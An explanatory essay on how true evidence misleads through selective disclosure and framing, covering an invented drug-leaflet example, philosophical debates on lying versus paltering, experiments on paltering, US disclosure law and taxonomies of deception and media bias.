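# Selective disclosure and framing: how true evidence is used to mislead, and how it is detected

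## What does it mean to mislead people with true evidence?

Selective disclosure is presenting only part of the relevant evidence one holds, chosen for the conclusion it supports. Framing is presenting the same evidence through a particular wording, order, emphasis, unit or comparison. A person, an institution or an AI system can use either to lead others to a false conclusion without stating anything false, and a fact-checker who checks each statement separately may find nothing to correct. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and medical researchers have studied the problem, often under different names, as have language model researchers more recently.

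In every case, a sender presents some of the evidence they hold, and an audience (the "receiver" in economics) draws a conclusion from what it sees. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) gives some everyday examples: a journalist who picks news events by how they reflect on a candidate, a defence lawyer who picks what to present in court, and a firm that advertises only some features of its product. These senders can choose which evidence to present but cannot forge it. The evidence is also noisy, meaning that each item is an imperfect guide to the truth, so a genuine item can still suggest a false conclusion.

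In the economists' model of this situation, a sender has N pieces of evidence and can show the audience at most K of them. The audience wants to judge the matter correctly, while the sender wants the audience's judgement to be as high as possible, whatever the truth is. If K equals N, the sender can hold back bad news only by showing fewer than K pieces. This is concealment, and it leaves a gap that the audience may notice. If N is larger than K, the sender can show the K most favourable pieces and leave no visible gap. This is selection. For example, a student who may submit three letters of recommendation leaves a gap by submitting only one, but not by collecting ten and submitting the best three.

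### An invented example: the leaflet

In an invented example, a company tested a drug in five trials of equal size, all in patients who had already had a heart attack. The results were as follows.

| | Heart attacks without the drug | Heart attacks with the drug | Serious bleeding without the drug | Serious bleeding with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials 1 and 2 | 2 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 |
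| Trials 3, 4 and 5 | 2 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 |

The company then prints a leaflet for the public that reads, in full, "In two trials the drug halved the risk of heart attack. It is generally well tolerated."

A reader will probably conclude that the drug would halve their risk of a heart attack with little harm. The five trials do not support that. For people who have already had a heart attack, the benefit is small and appeared in only two of the five trials, and across all five the drug caused more bleeds than it prevented heart attacks. The trials provide almost no evidence about everybody else. The company could still defend both sentences, which it got from the trial results in four steps.

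The plainest way to mislead with true evidence is to withhold counterevidence. The company left out three trials in which the drug did nothing for the heart. The words "in two trials" are accurate, but they would be just as accurate if the company had run only two trials or as many as twenty, and a reader who has no reason to suspect further trials will assume there were none. In the economists' model, N is five, K is two, and the company has shown its best two. The opening sentence is therefore a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because it leaves out something needed to understand it.

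Choosing a metric is a subtler way to mislead. The leaflet's "halved" is correct, since heart attacks fell from two per 100 patients to one. Saying that one patient in 100 avoided a heart attack in those two trials would have been equally correct. The company had several accurate ways to state the same result and chose the one that sounds largest.

The company also leaves out that all the patients were heart-attack survivors, which most members of the general public are not. This omission lets a healthy reader take "the risk of heart attack" to mean their own risk, though the wording doesn't force that reading.

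The second sentence downplays a risk. Serious bleeding doubled in every trial, which makes it the company's most consistent result, but the leaflet's readers see "generally well tolerated" instead. The phrase is hard to call false, because 98 patients in 100 had no serious bleed. But the company used "halved" for a fall from 2 to 1, so it could have used "doubled" for the rise in serious bleeding from 1 to 2.

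Withholding the three trials and removing the context are selective disclosure, and the choice of "halved" is framing. The sentence about tolerance is both, because it omits the bleeding figures and puts a reassuring summary where a careful reader would have looked for them. If the company had said nothing about side effects, some readers would have noticed and wondered why. The summary makes the omission harder to notice.

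The moves are also independent of one another. If the company corrected one by disclosing that three further trials found no effect on heart attacks, a healthy reader would still believe that the trials were on people like him and would still know nothing about the bleeding.

### Every report selects

Omission alone cannot explain what the company did wrong, because every report leaves things out. A complete report of the five trials would have to include every patient's age, dose, blood pressure and date of admission, and even then it would be limited to what somebody had decided at the start to measure.

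Walter Lippmann made this point about newspapers in *Public Opinion* (1922). A page has a fixed size and a fixed deadline, and a caption has room for only so many letters. The newspaper that reaches the reader reflects "a whole series of selections" about which items to print, in what position, at what length and with what emphasis. "There are no objective standards here", he wrote, only conventions. He noted that telling the truth about the steelworkers of Pittsburgh had taken a staff of investigators, a great deal of time and several fat volumes, and that no daily newspaper could do that routinely. Farina and colleagues list similar limits: column space and airtime for journalists, expensive advertising space and short attention for firms, and a cap on recommendation letters for students.

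So selecting evidence is misleading only when it leaves the audience with a conclusion that the full evidence would not support. The company could have printed, "In two of five trials on heart-attack survivors, the drug cut heart attacks. In all five, it raised serious bleeding." That version is four words longer than the original and leaves out nearly as much, including every number about patients. It could also make a nervous reader imagine more bleeding than there was. But a reader who acts on it will not be far wrong about the drug, as a reader who acts on the original may be.

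The two leaflets differ in how they treat material facts, which are facts that could reasonably change the audience's conclusion or decision. The three disappointing trials, the bleeding and the kind of patient are all material, but the colour of the tablets is not. A reporter can omit any number of immaterial facts and still be fair, but omitting even one material fact may be enough to mislead.

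The result of this test depends on the audience. A cardiologist who already knows all five trials could read the original leaflet without being misled, while the same words could mislead another reader. A jury knows that the defence lawyer is presenting one side and also hears the prosecution, but the reader of a leaflet usually has neither advantage. Farina and colleagues design their experiment so that both the sender and the audience know how large the pool of evidence is, but they note that outside the laboratory often only the sender knows this. A leaflet reader who knew that there were five trials could at least ask about the other three.

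In this test, "a conclusion the full evidence would not support" also has to include a conclusion held too firmly. If later research proved the drug excellent, the leaflet's readers would have been right, but only by luck, because the leaflet gave them far more confidence than five trials with mixed results could justify at the time.

Experts may also disagree about what the full evidence supports. How many prevented heart attacks make up for one serious bleed depends partly on what patients care about, so two honest reporters could weigh it differently and write different leaflets. The original leaflet is not a case of such disagreement, because nobody who had seen all five results would advise a healthy person based on those two sentences.

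### Steering, error and self-deception

The company has looked guilty so far, but any one of three people might have written exactly the same leaflet.

One writer has read all five trials, knows what they show together, and deliberately picks the two good ones because they will sell the drug. Another is a copywriter whose colleague gave him two trial reports and a note that patients tolerated the drug well. He faithfully reports everything he was given, so his mistake is honest. The last has spent ten years developing the drug and believes in it. When three trials disappointed, she looked for faults in their design and found some, as one can in most trials. She never looked as hard at the two successes. She now sincerely thinks that the two good trials are the only sound ones and that mentioning the others would confuse people. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which wanting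 a conclusion affects which evidence a person examines and how strictly, without the person noticing.

The leaflet's reader is equally badly off in all three cases and cannot tell from the text which one applies. Knowing which reports the writer had would identify the copywriter, but it would not distinguish the cynic from the believer, who had the same five. The difference matters for blame and for choosing a remedy. The threat of a fine may restrain the cynic, but it does little for the copywriter, who needed the other three reports, or for the believer, who would pay the fine still convinced that she had been accurate.

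Lippmann thought people were too quick to blame slanted news on cynicism. He found that newspaper coverage of strikes rarely mentioned the issues in dispute in the headlines, and sometimes left them out of the story entirely, while it stressed the inconvenience to the public throughout. Workers and reformers took this for deliberate misrepresentation, but Lippmann attributed most of it to practical difficulty. A reporter can see a walkout and a reader can feel it, whereas a foreman's temper or the monotony of a machine takes long investigation to establish and many columns to make plausible. The coverage was slanted against the workers, but on his account this didn't require anyone to intend it.

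Lippmann did think the plotters were real, however. Companies and public bodies hire press agents to stand between them and the newspapers and to choose which facts to pass on. He called the press agent "censor and propagandist, responsible only to his employers". Steering and honest error combine when the press agent gives the reporter a clear picture of a confusing situation and the reporter, short of time, passes it on in good faith. The public then receives filtered evidence, which is what remains after some results have been let through and others held back, even though the last person to handle it may have filtered nothing.

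### Where the idea comes from

The worry about missing evidence is far older than the press. In an ancient story, somebody shows the Greek atheist Diagoras of Melos the temple offerings left by people who had prayed in a storm and survived. Diagoras answers that many others had prayed and drowned, and nobody had put up a memorial to their prayers. The offerings were genuine, but only survivors could have left them.

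Logicians later treated this as an error in reasoning, the fallacy of incomplete evidence. John Stuart Mill discussed it in his *Logic* of 1843 under the heading of non-observation. He argued that when people are more likely to remember and record the instances on one side of a question, they will overlook those on the other, especially if somebody has a strong motive to keep the favored instances in memory. He explained the success of quack doctors and fortune-tellers this way. His main example was the almanac. Many of its weather forecasts failed every season and a few came true, but those few were enough to keep the forecaster credible to readers who did not keep count.

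Mill also noticed that such a case contains two defects that people easily confuse: someone treats thin evidence as sufficient, and the evidence is thin when better evidence was available. A reader who trusts the leaflet's two trials makes the first mistake, while the company is responsible for the second defect. Most of Mill's discussion concerns the observer, though, and his fallacy doesn't require a sender, because the observer's own memory can filter the evidence. The modern name for the practice, cherry-picking, has the same ambiguity, since people use it for both careless and calculated selection. It comes from the picker who takes only the ripest fruit, so that someone who sees the basket overestimates the quality of the tree's fruit.

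By Lippmann's time, selecting facts had become a profession. He quoted the newspaperman Frank Cobb, who told an audience in 1919 that the New York papers had counted about twelve hundred regularly employed press agents shortly before the First World War. Economists who study media slant have since returned to Lippmann's argument. Farina and colleagues quote his sentence about selections and connect it to later work that treats filtering facts as one of the main sources of slant in the news.

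The best-known phrase for a speaker's selective use of the truth, "economy of truth", began as praise. The politician Edmund Burke used it in a public letter of 1796 arguing against peace with revolutionary France. He ruled out falsehood and delusion in every case, but held that "there is an economy of truth", a form of self-restraint in which a person tells the truth in measured amounts so as to be able to go on telling it. He thought a government might keep quiet about its grounds for a particular measure, though rarely about the broad grounds of its policy, and that it owed the public "the difficulties of the case, as well as its fair side", a standard the leaflet does not meet.

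In 1986 Robert Armstrong, the head of the British civil service, gave evidence in an Australian court about a letter in which he had asked a publisher for copies of a book. The letter implied that the government had no copy, when in fact it had one. Armstrong agreed that he had given a misleading impression and had known it at the time, but he would not agree that he had lied. He told the court that a lie was "a straight untruth" and that he had perhaps been "being economical with the truth". His political opponents thought the distinction absurd.

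## Is it lying, and is it any better than lying?

Most philosophers would agree with Armstrong that a letter is not a lie if it implies something false without stating it. But they disagree about where to draw the line between lying and misleading, and about whether misleading someone without lying is any better than lying.

### What makes a statement a lie

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), no definition of lying has universal support, but the most widely accepted one has four conditions. The speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, because he thinks the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens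 to be in the cemetery, so the statement is true, but by this definition the prisoner still lied.

By the standard definition, lying means saying something you believe is false, so people can mislead with true evidence without lying. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) asked participants to imagine selling a used car online. Twice in the past year the car would not start, and a mechanic had to fix it both times. It also drives smoothly, and last week it started without trouble at −5 degrees Fahrenheit (about −21 Celsius). A buyer asks, "Has this car ever had problems?" A seller who answers "never" is lying. A seller who mentions only the smooth drive and the cold start believes everything he says, so by that definition he isn't lying. He is paltering, which means actively using true statements to create a false impression.

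Philosophers have argued longest about the fourth condition, the intention to deceive. Thomas Carson describes a student who has cheated in an exam and knows that the dean only punishes students who confess. The student denies cheating. He doesn't expect the dean to believe him and may even enjoy the dean's knowing. Carson thinks this is plainly a lie, because on his account to lie is to vouch for the truth of something one does not believe. Andreas Stokke also counts it as a lie. For him, to assert something is to propose that everybody in the conversation accept it for the purposes of that conversation, and a liar proposes this about something he believes to be false.

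Both accounts have trouble with the case that motivated them. If the dean already knows the truth, it is hard to see what the student could be guaranteeing to him. And people sometimes accept a known falsehood for convenience, as when two party guests talk about "the man drinking a martini" although both can see that it isn't a martini. Getting someone to accept a falsehood only in that sense hardly seems enough for a lie. Some defenders of the traditional definition reply that the student does intend to deceive.

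The used-car seller isn't lying on either side of this argument, because he intends to deceive but doesn't state anything he disbelieves. A minority of writers would still call him a liar, because they count any statement made in order to deceive, true or not, and a few would also count withholding information. But "lying" would then mean the same as "intentionally deceiving", and English would need a new word for what the seller who falsely answers "never" does.

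A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but a speaker has deceived someone only if that person ends up believing something false. Deception also doesn't require a statement. Someone who packs a suitcase in view of a burglar can make him think, wrongly, that they are going away. A palterer whose true statements lead a buyer to a false belief has therefore deceived the buyer without lying.

### How a true answer conveys a false one

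The philosopher Paul Grice described the mechanism in lectures he gave in 1967 and published in 1975 as *Logic and Conversation*. He argued that listeners understand more than a speaker's words mean because they assume the speaker is cooperating with them. A cooperative speaker gives as much information as the occasion needs, says only what he believes and has grounds for, keeps to the point and is clear. An implicature is something a speaker conveys by relying on this assumption of cooperation, without saying it.

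Spelled out, the buyer's reasoning about the car goes like this:

1. The seller told me about smooth driving and one cold morning. Taken literally, that doesn't answer my question, since a car with a terrible history can start well once.
2. I assume that he is trying to answer it.
3. Someone trying to answer it would reply like this only if the cold morning was typical and he had no breakdowns to report.
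4. He can see that I will think so, and he has done nothing to stop me.
5. So he is telling me that the car has had no problems.

People reason this way unconsciously, in a moment at most. The reasoning is sound except for the assumption in step 2. Grice remarked that a speaker who breaks one of these expectations while appearing to keep them all is liable to mislead.

He also supplied a test for telling an implicature from the meaning of the words. The seller could add "although it failed to start twice last year" without contradicting himself, but not if he had answered that the car had never had problems. The buyer therefore infers from the palter that the car is trouble-free, though the seller didn't say so. The leaflet's "in two trials" works the same way. Readers assume that a company trying to inform them would have mentioned any other trials, so they don't suspect the other three.

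### The line between saying and conveying

Jennifer Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), follows Grice's distinction in defining a liar as someone who says something he believes to be false, and a misleader as someone who only conveys it. But hardly any sentence says anything definite without context. "It started last week" is neither true nor false until we know what "it" refers to. Saul counts context as contributing to what a speaker says only when the sentence couldn't be true or false without it. So context determines which car the seller means, but it doesn't add "and it has been like that all year", because the sentence can be true or false without that addition.

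In January 1998 an interviewer asked President Clinton about Monica Lewinsky, and he replied that "there is not a sexual relationship". The relationship had ended months earlier. Rogers and colleagues point out that the present tense made the answer technically true, while many viewers took it to cover the past as well. Under Saul's rule, Clinton was misleading rather than lying, because he conveyed something false about the previous years without saying it.

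Emanuel Viebahn, in *The Lying-Misleading Distinction* (2021), proposes looking at commitment instead. A speaker commits himself to a claim when he takes on the job of justifying it if challenged. A liar commits himself to a claim he believes is false, which a misleader avoids doing. If the buyer complains, the palterer can reply, shabbily but consistently, that he never claimed the car was trouble-free and only described how it ran last week.

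Saul and Viebahn agree about that seller but disagree about one who answers the buyer's question with "Do pigs fly?" A rhetorical question doesn't state anything, so he has said nothing false, and Saul's definition explicitly sets non-literal speech aside. But he can't coherently deny having told the buyer that the car was fine, so he has lied on Viebahn's commitment account, which seems the better verdict.

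The trouble with commitment is that it comes in degrees. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from two linguists, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him last night. She could later say that she never claimed not to have seen him, and her words would allow it, but John could fairly find the denial hollow. Paul Faulkner holds that an implication can be so clear that the speaker has simply told the listener the thing implied. In such cases he is prepared to call an answer to a direct question a lie, even though every word in it is true.

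### Is misleading any better?

Many people think that misleading someone is a lesser wrong than lying to them. Jonathan Adler defended this view in *Lying, Deceiving, or Falsely Implicating* (1997), arguing that adults are responsible for their own inferences. The seller stated two true facts about the car, and the buyer generalized from one cold morning to a whole year, so the buyer shares responsibility for the mistake. If the seller had lied and said "never", the buyer would not have needed to infer anything and would share none of the responsibility.

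Charles Fried's account of assertion also supports the same side. He thinks that anyone who states something implicitly promises that it is true. In lying, "the promise is made and broken at the same moment", but a palterer keeps it because the statement is true.

Deniability also helps the listener, though it is usually counted as the speaker's advantage. An answer that doesn't quite fit the question gives the buyer a clue that a flat "never" would not. The buyer can write back, "Yes, but has it ever failed to start?", and the seller must then confess, lie or visibly dodge.

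Saul thinks that these considerations fail, and that choosing to mislead rather than lie usually makes no moral difference to the act. The seller picked his facts so that the buyer would draw the false conclusion, and the buyer reasoned sensibly. Adler himself accepts that a speaker directly intends a false implicature. Saul argues that even a victim's carelessness does not reduce the wrongdoer's guilt, just as an open window does not reduce a burglar's. Her strongest example is a cook who wants to kill a guest with a severe peanut allergy and fries the dinner in peanut oil. When the guest asks, the cook truthfully answers that he didn't put any peanuts in, but nobody thinks better of him because his answer was accurate.

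Saul allows exceptions. In a courtroom, a misleading answer may be less bad than perjury, because lawyers have the training and the opportunity to press a witness whose answer doesn't fit, and everybody knows that this is their job. She also separates the act from the person. Suppose someone saw a dying woman's son yesterday and knows that he died an hour later. She can't bring herself to tell the woman "he's fine", so she says that he was happy and healthy when she saw him. Saul thinks this answer is no better than the lie would have been, but that the trouble she took to avoid lying can speak well of her character.

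Bernard Williams argued in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) that the preference for misleading over lying makes a fetish of assertion. He thought deceit is wrong because the deceiver exploits another person's trust, and the buyer relies on the seller to answer helpfully as much as truthfully. On this view, the promise Fried describes looks too narrow. If the seller implicitly promises anything by replying, he surely promises more than that each sentence will be true.

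Saul and Williams have the stronger argument about the used car. The buyer asked the right question and drew the inference the seller had designed. Adler's best remaining point is that the buyer can ask a follow-up question, but he must first notice that something is missing, so the point is weakest when the palter is good. A clumsy palter may do less harm than a lie because it fails more often, but Saul's claim is about cases that are otherwise equal, including in their odds of success. The question is still open, however, and Holger Baumann defends the common preference for misleading over lying against both Saul and Williams in a 2015 article whose abstract appears on PhilArchive.

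### What palterers and their targets think

Rogers and colleagues tested how people actually judge paltering and what it earns them, in two pilot studies and six experiments.

The first pilot tested whether paltering makes sense to ordinary people as a concept. A hundred online participants read definitions of paltering, lying by commission (making a false statement) and lying by omission (failing to correct a mistaken belief), then sorted nine deceptive acts into these categories. They classified 7.9 correctly on average, and were no worse at classifying palters than the other acts. In the second pilot, 184 managers on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School described their own habits. About 52% admitted to paltering in some or most of their negotiations and 57% to leaving mistaken beliefs uncorrected, but only 21% to making false statements. About a third thought their palters were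 honest.

The first experiment used the car sale to measure that preference with money at stake. One group of participants could tell the buyer the truth or lie, and another could tell the truth or palter. Telling the truth gave a 30% chance of making the sale and earning a one-dollar bonus, paltering gave 60%, and lying gave 80%. Although lying paid better, only 55% of those who could lie did, while 71% of those who could palter did. No participant chose directly between lying and paltering, which would have been a cleaner test, but the obvious explanation is that people are uneasy about making false statements.

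The second experiment came closest to real bargaining. Eighty students each sold an imaginary plot of land, face to face, to a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The buyer planned to develop the land commercially, which made it worth far more. When the seller asked about the plan, the buyer either admitted it, claimed to be building homes, or replied that his firm had only ever developed residential property.

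| The buyer's answer | Lowest price sellers would accept | Sellers who guessed the commercial plan | Buyer's honesty, rated by sellers after the reveal (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.6 million | 92% | 6.0 |
| Palter | $46.5 million | 8% | 3.0 |
| Lie | $45.2 million | 3% | 2.3 |

The palter worked almost as well as the lie. Once the researchers revealed the plan, sellers' willingness to deal with the buyer again fell by roughly two points out of seven, whether he had paltered or lied. A third experiment, in which 155 people imagined a similar sale online, gave similar results.

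Rogers and colleagues conclude that targets judge a palter about as harshly as a lie. They found no statistically significant difference, but the lie scored slightly worse on honesty in the face-to-face experiment and on trust in the online one. Eighty sellers in three groups are too few to rule out a modest real difference.

In a fourth experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 258 people to be either the seller or the buyer of the car and asked them to rate the same palter. Sellers rated their own ethics at 3.4 out of 7, while buyers rated the sellers' ethics at 2.5. Because the roles were assigned at random, the difference came from the role rather than the people in it. Palterers roughly share Adler's view and their targets roughly share Saul's, so anyone who takes comfort in Adler's argument while selling a car has reason to distrust that comfort. The size of the gap is less certain,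 because the instructions told buyers outright that the seller had knowingly withheld the facts while creating the opposite impression.

The researchers then had 98 pairs bargain over the land by online chat, telling half the buyers to palter and the others to be honest. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, while their sellers rated it at 2.8. But buyers told to be honest also rated themselves higher than their sellers did, at 6.1 against 4.6, so paltering explains only part of the gap. The gap was wider for the buyers told to palter, but the difference between the two groups fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. A fifth of the buyers told to be honest also paltered anyway, which makes the groups harder to compare.

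More surprisingly, paltering did not pay on average in this experiment, even before the buyers' targets found out about it. Among pairs who reached a deal, buyers in the paltering group made $1.6 million more in the game's money. But 15% of their negotiations failed, against 2% in the honest group. Counting failures as zero profit, the two groups earned practically the same, $10.6 million and $10.5 million. Only eight negotiations failed, so the exact failure rates mean little.

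In the last experiment, 255 people imagined paltering about the car's engine. They thought worse of themselves when the buyer had asked about the engine (2.7 out of 7) than when he had only mentioned it and asked about dents (3.4). They also felt more obliged to disclose the problem.

Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025 after the university found that she had committed research misconduct. She denies the allegations. Chavez (2026) reported in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* that a federal judge dismissed all eight of her claims against Harvard in November 2026, without deciding whether she had committed misconduct. Gino has asked him to reconsider one of them. The papers at issue date from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, according to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) in *Former HBS Professor Francesca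 Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling in Harvard Lawsuit*, so the paltering paper is not among them.

It still matters who collected the paltering paper's data. Many Co-Authors, an online project, invited all 143 of Gino's co-authors to say who had collected the data for each study they shared with her. On the project's page about this paper, *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors say she took part in data collection only for the second pilot, the survey of managers. The fourth, Richard Zeckhauser, says he doesn't know. Todd Rogers adds that he has the survey's raw data and has posted them. The project hasn't vetted any of this. If the three are right, the six experiments don't rest on data that Gino collected, and the extra doubt applies to the managers' percentages, which were already self-reports.

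### When silence alone deceives

A seller who says nothing about the engine to a buyer who doesn't ask has not lied on the standard definition, because he has made no statement. It is harder to say whether he has deceived the buyer. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia differs from someone who believes it is Riga, and many philosophers would say that merely keeping a person ignorant is not deceiving him. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan also recognise deception by omission, which includes knowingly letting a false belief stand. Joseph Ellin's definition, as *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* gives it, covers deliberately withholding information when this misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion.

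Silence can lead someone to a false conclusion in the same way as Grice's implicatures. A car buyer reasons that he would have been told about any problem, and since he wasn't, there isn't one. This inference is reasonable only if the silent person could be expected to speak. A mechanic who inspects the car for the buyer and hands back the keys without comment conveys that it is sound, but a stranger at the next petrol pump who notices an oil leak and says nothing conveys nothing about the car. In *People v. Meza*, a Californian case of 1987, a prospective juror stayed silent and kept his hand down when the court put questions to the panel. Under that procedure his silence clearly meant "no", so the court treated it as a negative answer, and he was guilty of perjury.

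An accusation of deceiving by silence usually assumes a duty to speak, so it can't also prove that duty. An expectation is enough to produce the false belief. A seller who has always mentioned faults will mislead his regular customers the first time he leaves one out. But if their expectation was unreasonable, it is hard to blame him for disappointing it. The duty has to come from somewhere else, such as a professional role, a direct question, or something the sender said earlier that has since become untrue.

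Philosophers have disputed since antiquity how much a person must disclose. In *On Duties*, Cicero imagines a merchant who brings grain to Rhodes during a famine and knows that more grain ships are close behind him. The Stoic Diogenes of Babylon thought the merchant could keep quiet and sell at famine prices, since silence is not the same as concealment. His pupil Antipater thought the merchant owed the Rhodians everything he knew. Cicero sided with Antipater. He wrote that silence isn't always concealment, but becomes so when a man keeps others ignorant, for his own profit, of something they have an interest in knowing.

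### Where the law draws the line

American law began closer to the view of Diogenes of Babylon, that a trader need not volunteer everything he knows. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a New Orleans merchant learned that the War of 1812 was over before the news was public, and he bought a large quantity of tobacco before the price could rise. The seller had asked him whether there was any news that might affect the price. The Supreme Court held that the buyer had no duty to disclose what he knew, but that neither party may say or do anything that tends to deceive the other. It ordered a new trial to decide whether the buyer had done so.

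Once a party does speak, the rules depend on the setting. In perjury law, what matters is whether the statement is literally true. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. That was true, but he left out that he had also once had a personal account in Geneva. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out his conviction in 1973 because it was the lawyer's job to notice that the answer didn't fit the question and to press him, which is almost exactly Saul's courtroom exception.

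Investors can't cross-examine a company about its annual report, so securities law protects them. Rule 10b-5(b), the main American rule against securities fraud, forbids untrue statements of material fact and the omission of material facts needed to keep a company's statements from being misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court considered whether the ban on omissions also covers a company that says nothing.

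A Macquarie subsidiary stored fuel oil, much of it high in sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a limit on sulfur in ships' fuel, to take effect in 2020, which threatened demand for that oil. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public filings. In February 2018 it announced that its customers had contracted for less storage, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that a separate regulation had required Macquarie to report such known trends, and that its silence was therefore fraud.

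The Court unanimously rejected the argument. It distinguished half-truths from pure omissions, in which a speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no particular meaning. Justice Sotomayor compared a child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents he had dessert with one who doesn't mention the cake. Rule 10b-5(b) covers only the first case, because it applies to a missing fact only when the omission makes a statement misleading. Congress wrote a different rule for the documents companies use to register new shares. Investors can sue if those documents leave out a required fact, even if the omission made no statement misleading.

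Investors therefore cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) merely because a company broke a legal duty to disclose. The regulator can still act against the company, and investors can still sue if they find a statement that the missing fact made misleading. But a company with bad news now has some reason to say nothing rather than disclose only part of it. If the same rule governed used cars, a buyer could sue the seller who brought up the cold morning but not one who never mentioned the engine.

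Neither kind of claim succeeds unless the missing fact is material. Under the Supreme Court's test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a lower court's looser standard, under which it was enough that a shareholder might consider the fact important, because managers afraid of lawsuits might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The Court added in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen, such as a merger still under negotiation, depends on how likely the event is and how much it would matter.

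The drug company might argue that its extra bleeds were too few to be material, since they amounted to one patient in a hundred. Matrixx, the maker of the cold remedy Zicam, made a similar argument. It had told investors that business was growing strongly but did not disclose doctors' reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. It considered the reports immaterial because there were too few to be statistically significant. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Court unanimously refused to make statistical significance the cut-off. It reasoned that doctors and regulators act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so a reasonable investor may want to know about it too.

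## What kinds of misleading without falsehood are there?

Researchers who want to count misleading statements, or test an AI system for them, first need names for the different kinds, whereas a court only has to decide whether one particular omission broke a rule. Philosophers and researchers in communication, media and AI have all drawn up lists. The lists differ mainly because their makers wanted to know different things.

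### What happens to the belief

Chisholm and Feehan (1977) sorted deception by its effect on the victim's beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of their account, a victim can gain a false belief, keep a false belief, lose a true one, or never gain a true one. The deceiver can cause each outcome or let it happen, which makes eight forms. Most of the examples below come from the encyclopedia.

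| The victim | The deceiver acts | The deceiver lets it happen |
|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | Writes a book that seems to prove there are vampires in England | Says nothing while someone reads that the boss resigned for his health, knowing that the company forced him out |
| Keeps a false belief | Hides the presents from a child who has begun to doubt Santa Claus | Doesn't correct the child |
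| Loses a true belief | Distracts a forgetful person so that he forgets something for good | Doesn't stop the distraction |
| Never gains a true belief | Hides the part of the newspaper that reports a distant earthquake | Never mentions the earthquake |

Many philosophers reject the bottom two rows because being ignorant of something, such as the capital of Estonia, is not the same as being mistaken about it. Chisholm and Feehan themselves conceded that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception. This dispute matters less for selective disclosure, because keeping someone ignorant of some of the evidence can also make her mistaken. A reader who never hears about three failed drug trials will form her opinion of the drug from the two trials she knows about, and so end up with a false belief about it.

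Chisholm and Feehan also allow for unintentional deception. By their definition, the copywriter who faithfully reported the two trials he was given deceived his readers, just as the cynic did. Many other philosophers would say he only misled them, because they reserve "deceive" for misleading someone on purpose.

### Which expectation the speaker breaks

Information Manipulation Theory (1992), by the communication researcher Steven McCornack, classifies misleading messages by which of the listener's expectations they break. It builds on Grice's account of what listeners expect from a cooperative speaker: enough information (quantity), truthfulness (quality), relevance (relation) and clarity (manner). According to McCornack, a message misleads when the speaker breaks at least one of these expectations without letting the listener notice.

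A liar breaks the expectation of quality, but a speaker can mislead with true statements by breaking any of the other three. The used-car seller gave the buyer too little information. Mary broke the expectation of relevance when she answered John's question about Valentino by mentioning Valentino's illness. Clinton arguably broke the expectation of clarity by using the present tense, since viewers could not tell which period his denial covered.

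It matters that the speaker does this covertly. In one of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a philosophy student and says only that his English is excellent and his attendance regular. The teacher expects the reader to notice that he has written too little and conclude that the student is no good at philosophy. He has conveyed his real opinion, so he has misled nobody. The car seller also said too little, but he relied on the buyer not noticing.

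The four expectations overlap, so they work better as questions to ask about a message than as categories for sorting messages. For example, the seller's remark about the cold morning also didn't answer the buyer's question, so he broke the expectation of relation as well as that of quantity.

Selection is a bigger problem for Grice's maxims than overlap is. If a university asks for three letters of recommendation and a student submits the best three of the ten he collected, he breaks the maxim of quantity only if "enough information" includes some hint of how he chose them. The maxims don't directly include an expectation that a sample should be representative, although readers of references, reviews and trial results seem to rely on one.

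### What a reader can see in the text

Media researchers have mostly wanted categories that an annotator or a program can apply to a page of news. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) describes 38 types of bias in eight groups, developed from 26,464 sentences, nearly all German or English. Menzner and Leidner built the scheme alongside BiasScanner, their tool for highlighting bias in news articles, so their strictest rule is that an annotator must be able to recognise each type from a sentence or short passage without outside information. They also count bias whether or not the writer intended it, so the annotator doesn't have to guess at motives.

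Several of Menzner and Leidner's types apply to true statements. Cherry Picking means emphasising details that support a view and omitting those that would contest it. Magnitude means exaggerating or playing down how serious something is, and Vagueness means using wording too broad to have a precise meaning. No type covers missing context in general. The closest is Normalwashing, which means making a person, organisation or situation look normal by avoiding accurate but contentious descriptions and background. Menzner and Leidner also list missing context as a clue that can reveal cherry-picking, so they don't fully separate the two.

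Their example of cherry-picking comes from a conservative German newspaper, which reported that only half of respondents to a poll thought the public broadcaster ARD's programmes were politically balanced, while 22% thought they leaned left. It left out the 19% who thought they leaned right, and the German Press Council reprimanded the newspaper. A careful reader could have suspected an omission from the sentence alone, because the two figures leave more than a quarter of respondents unaccounted for. The leaflet's "in two trials" leaves no such gap, so rereading it would not reveal the other three trials.

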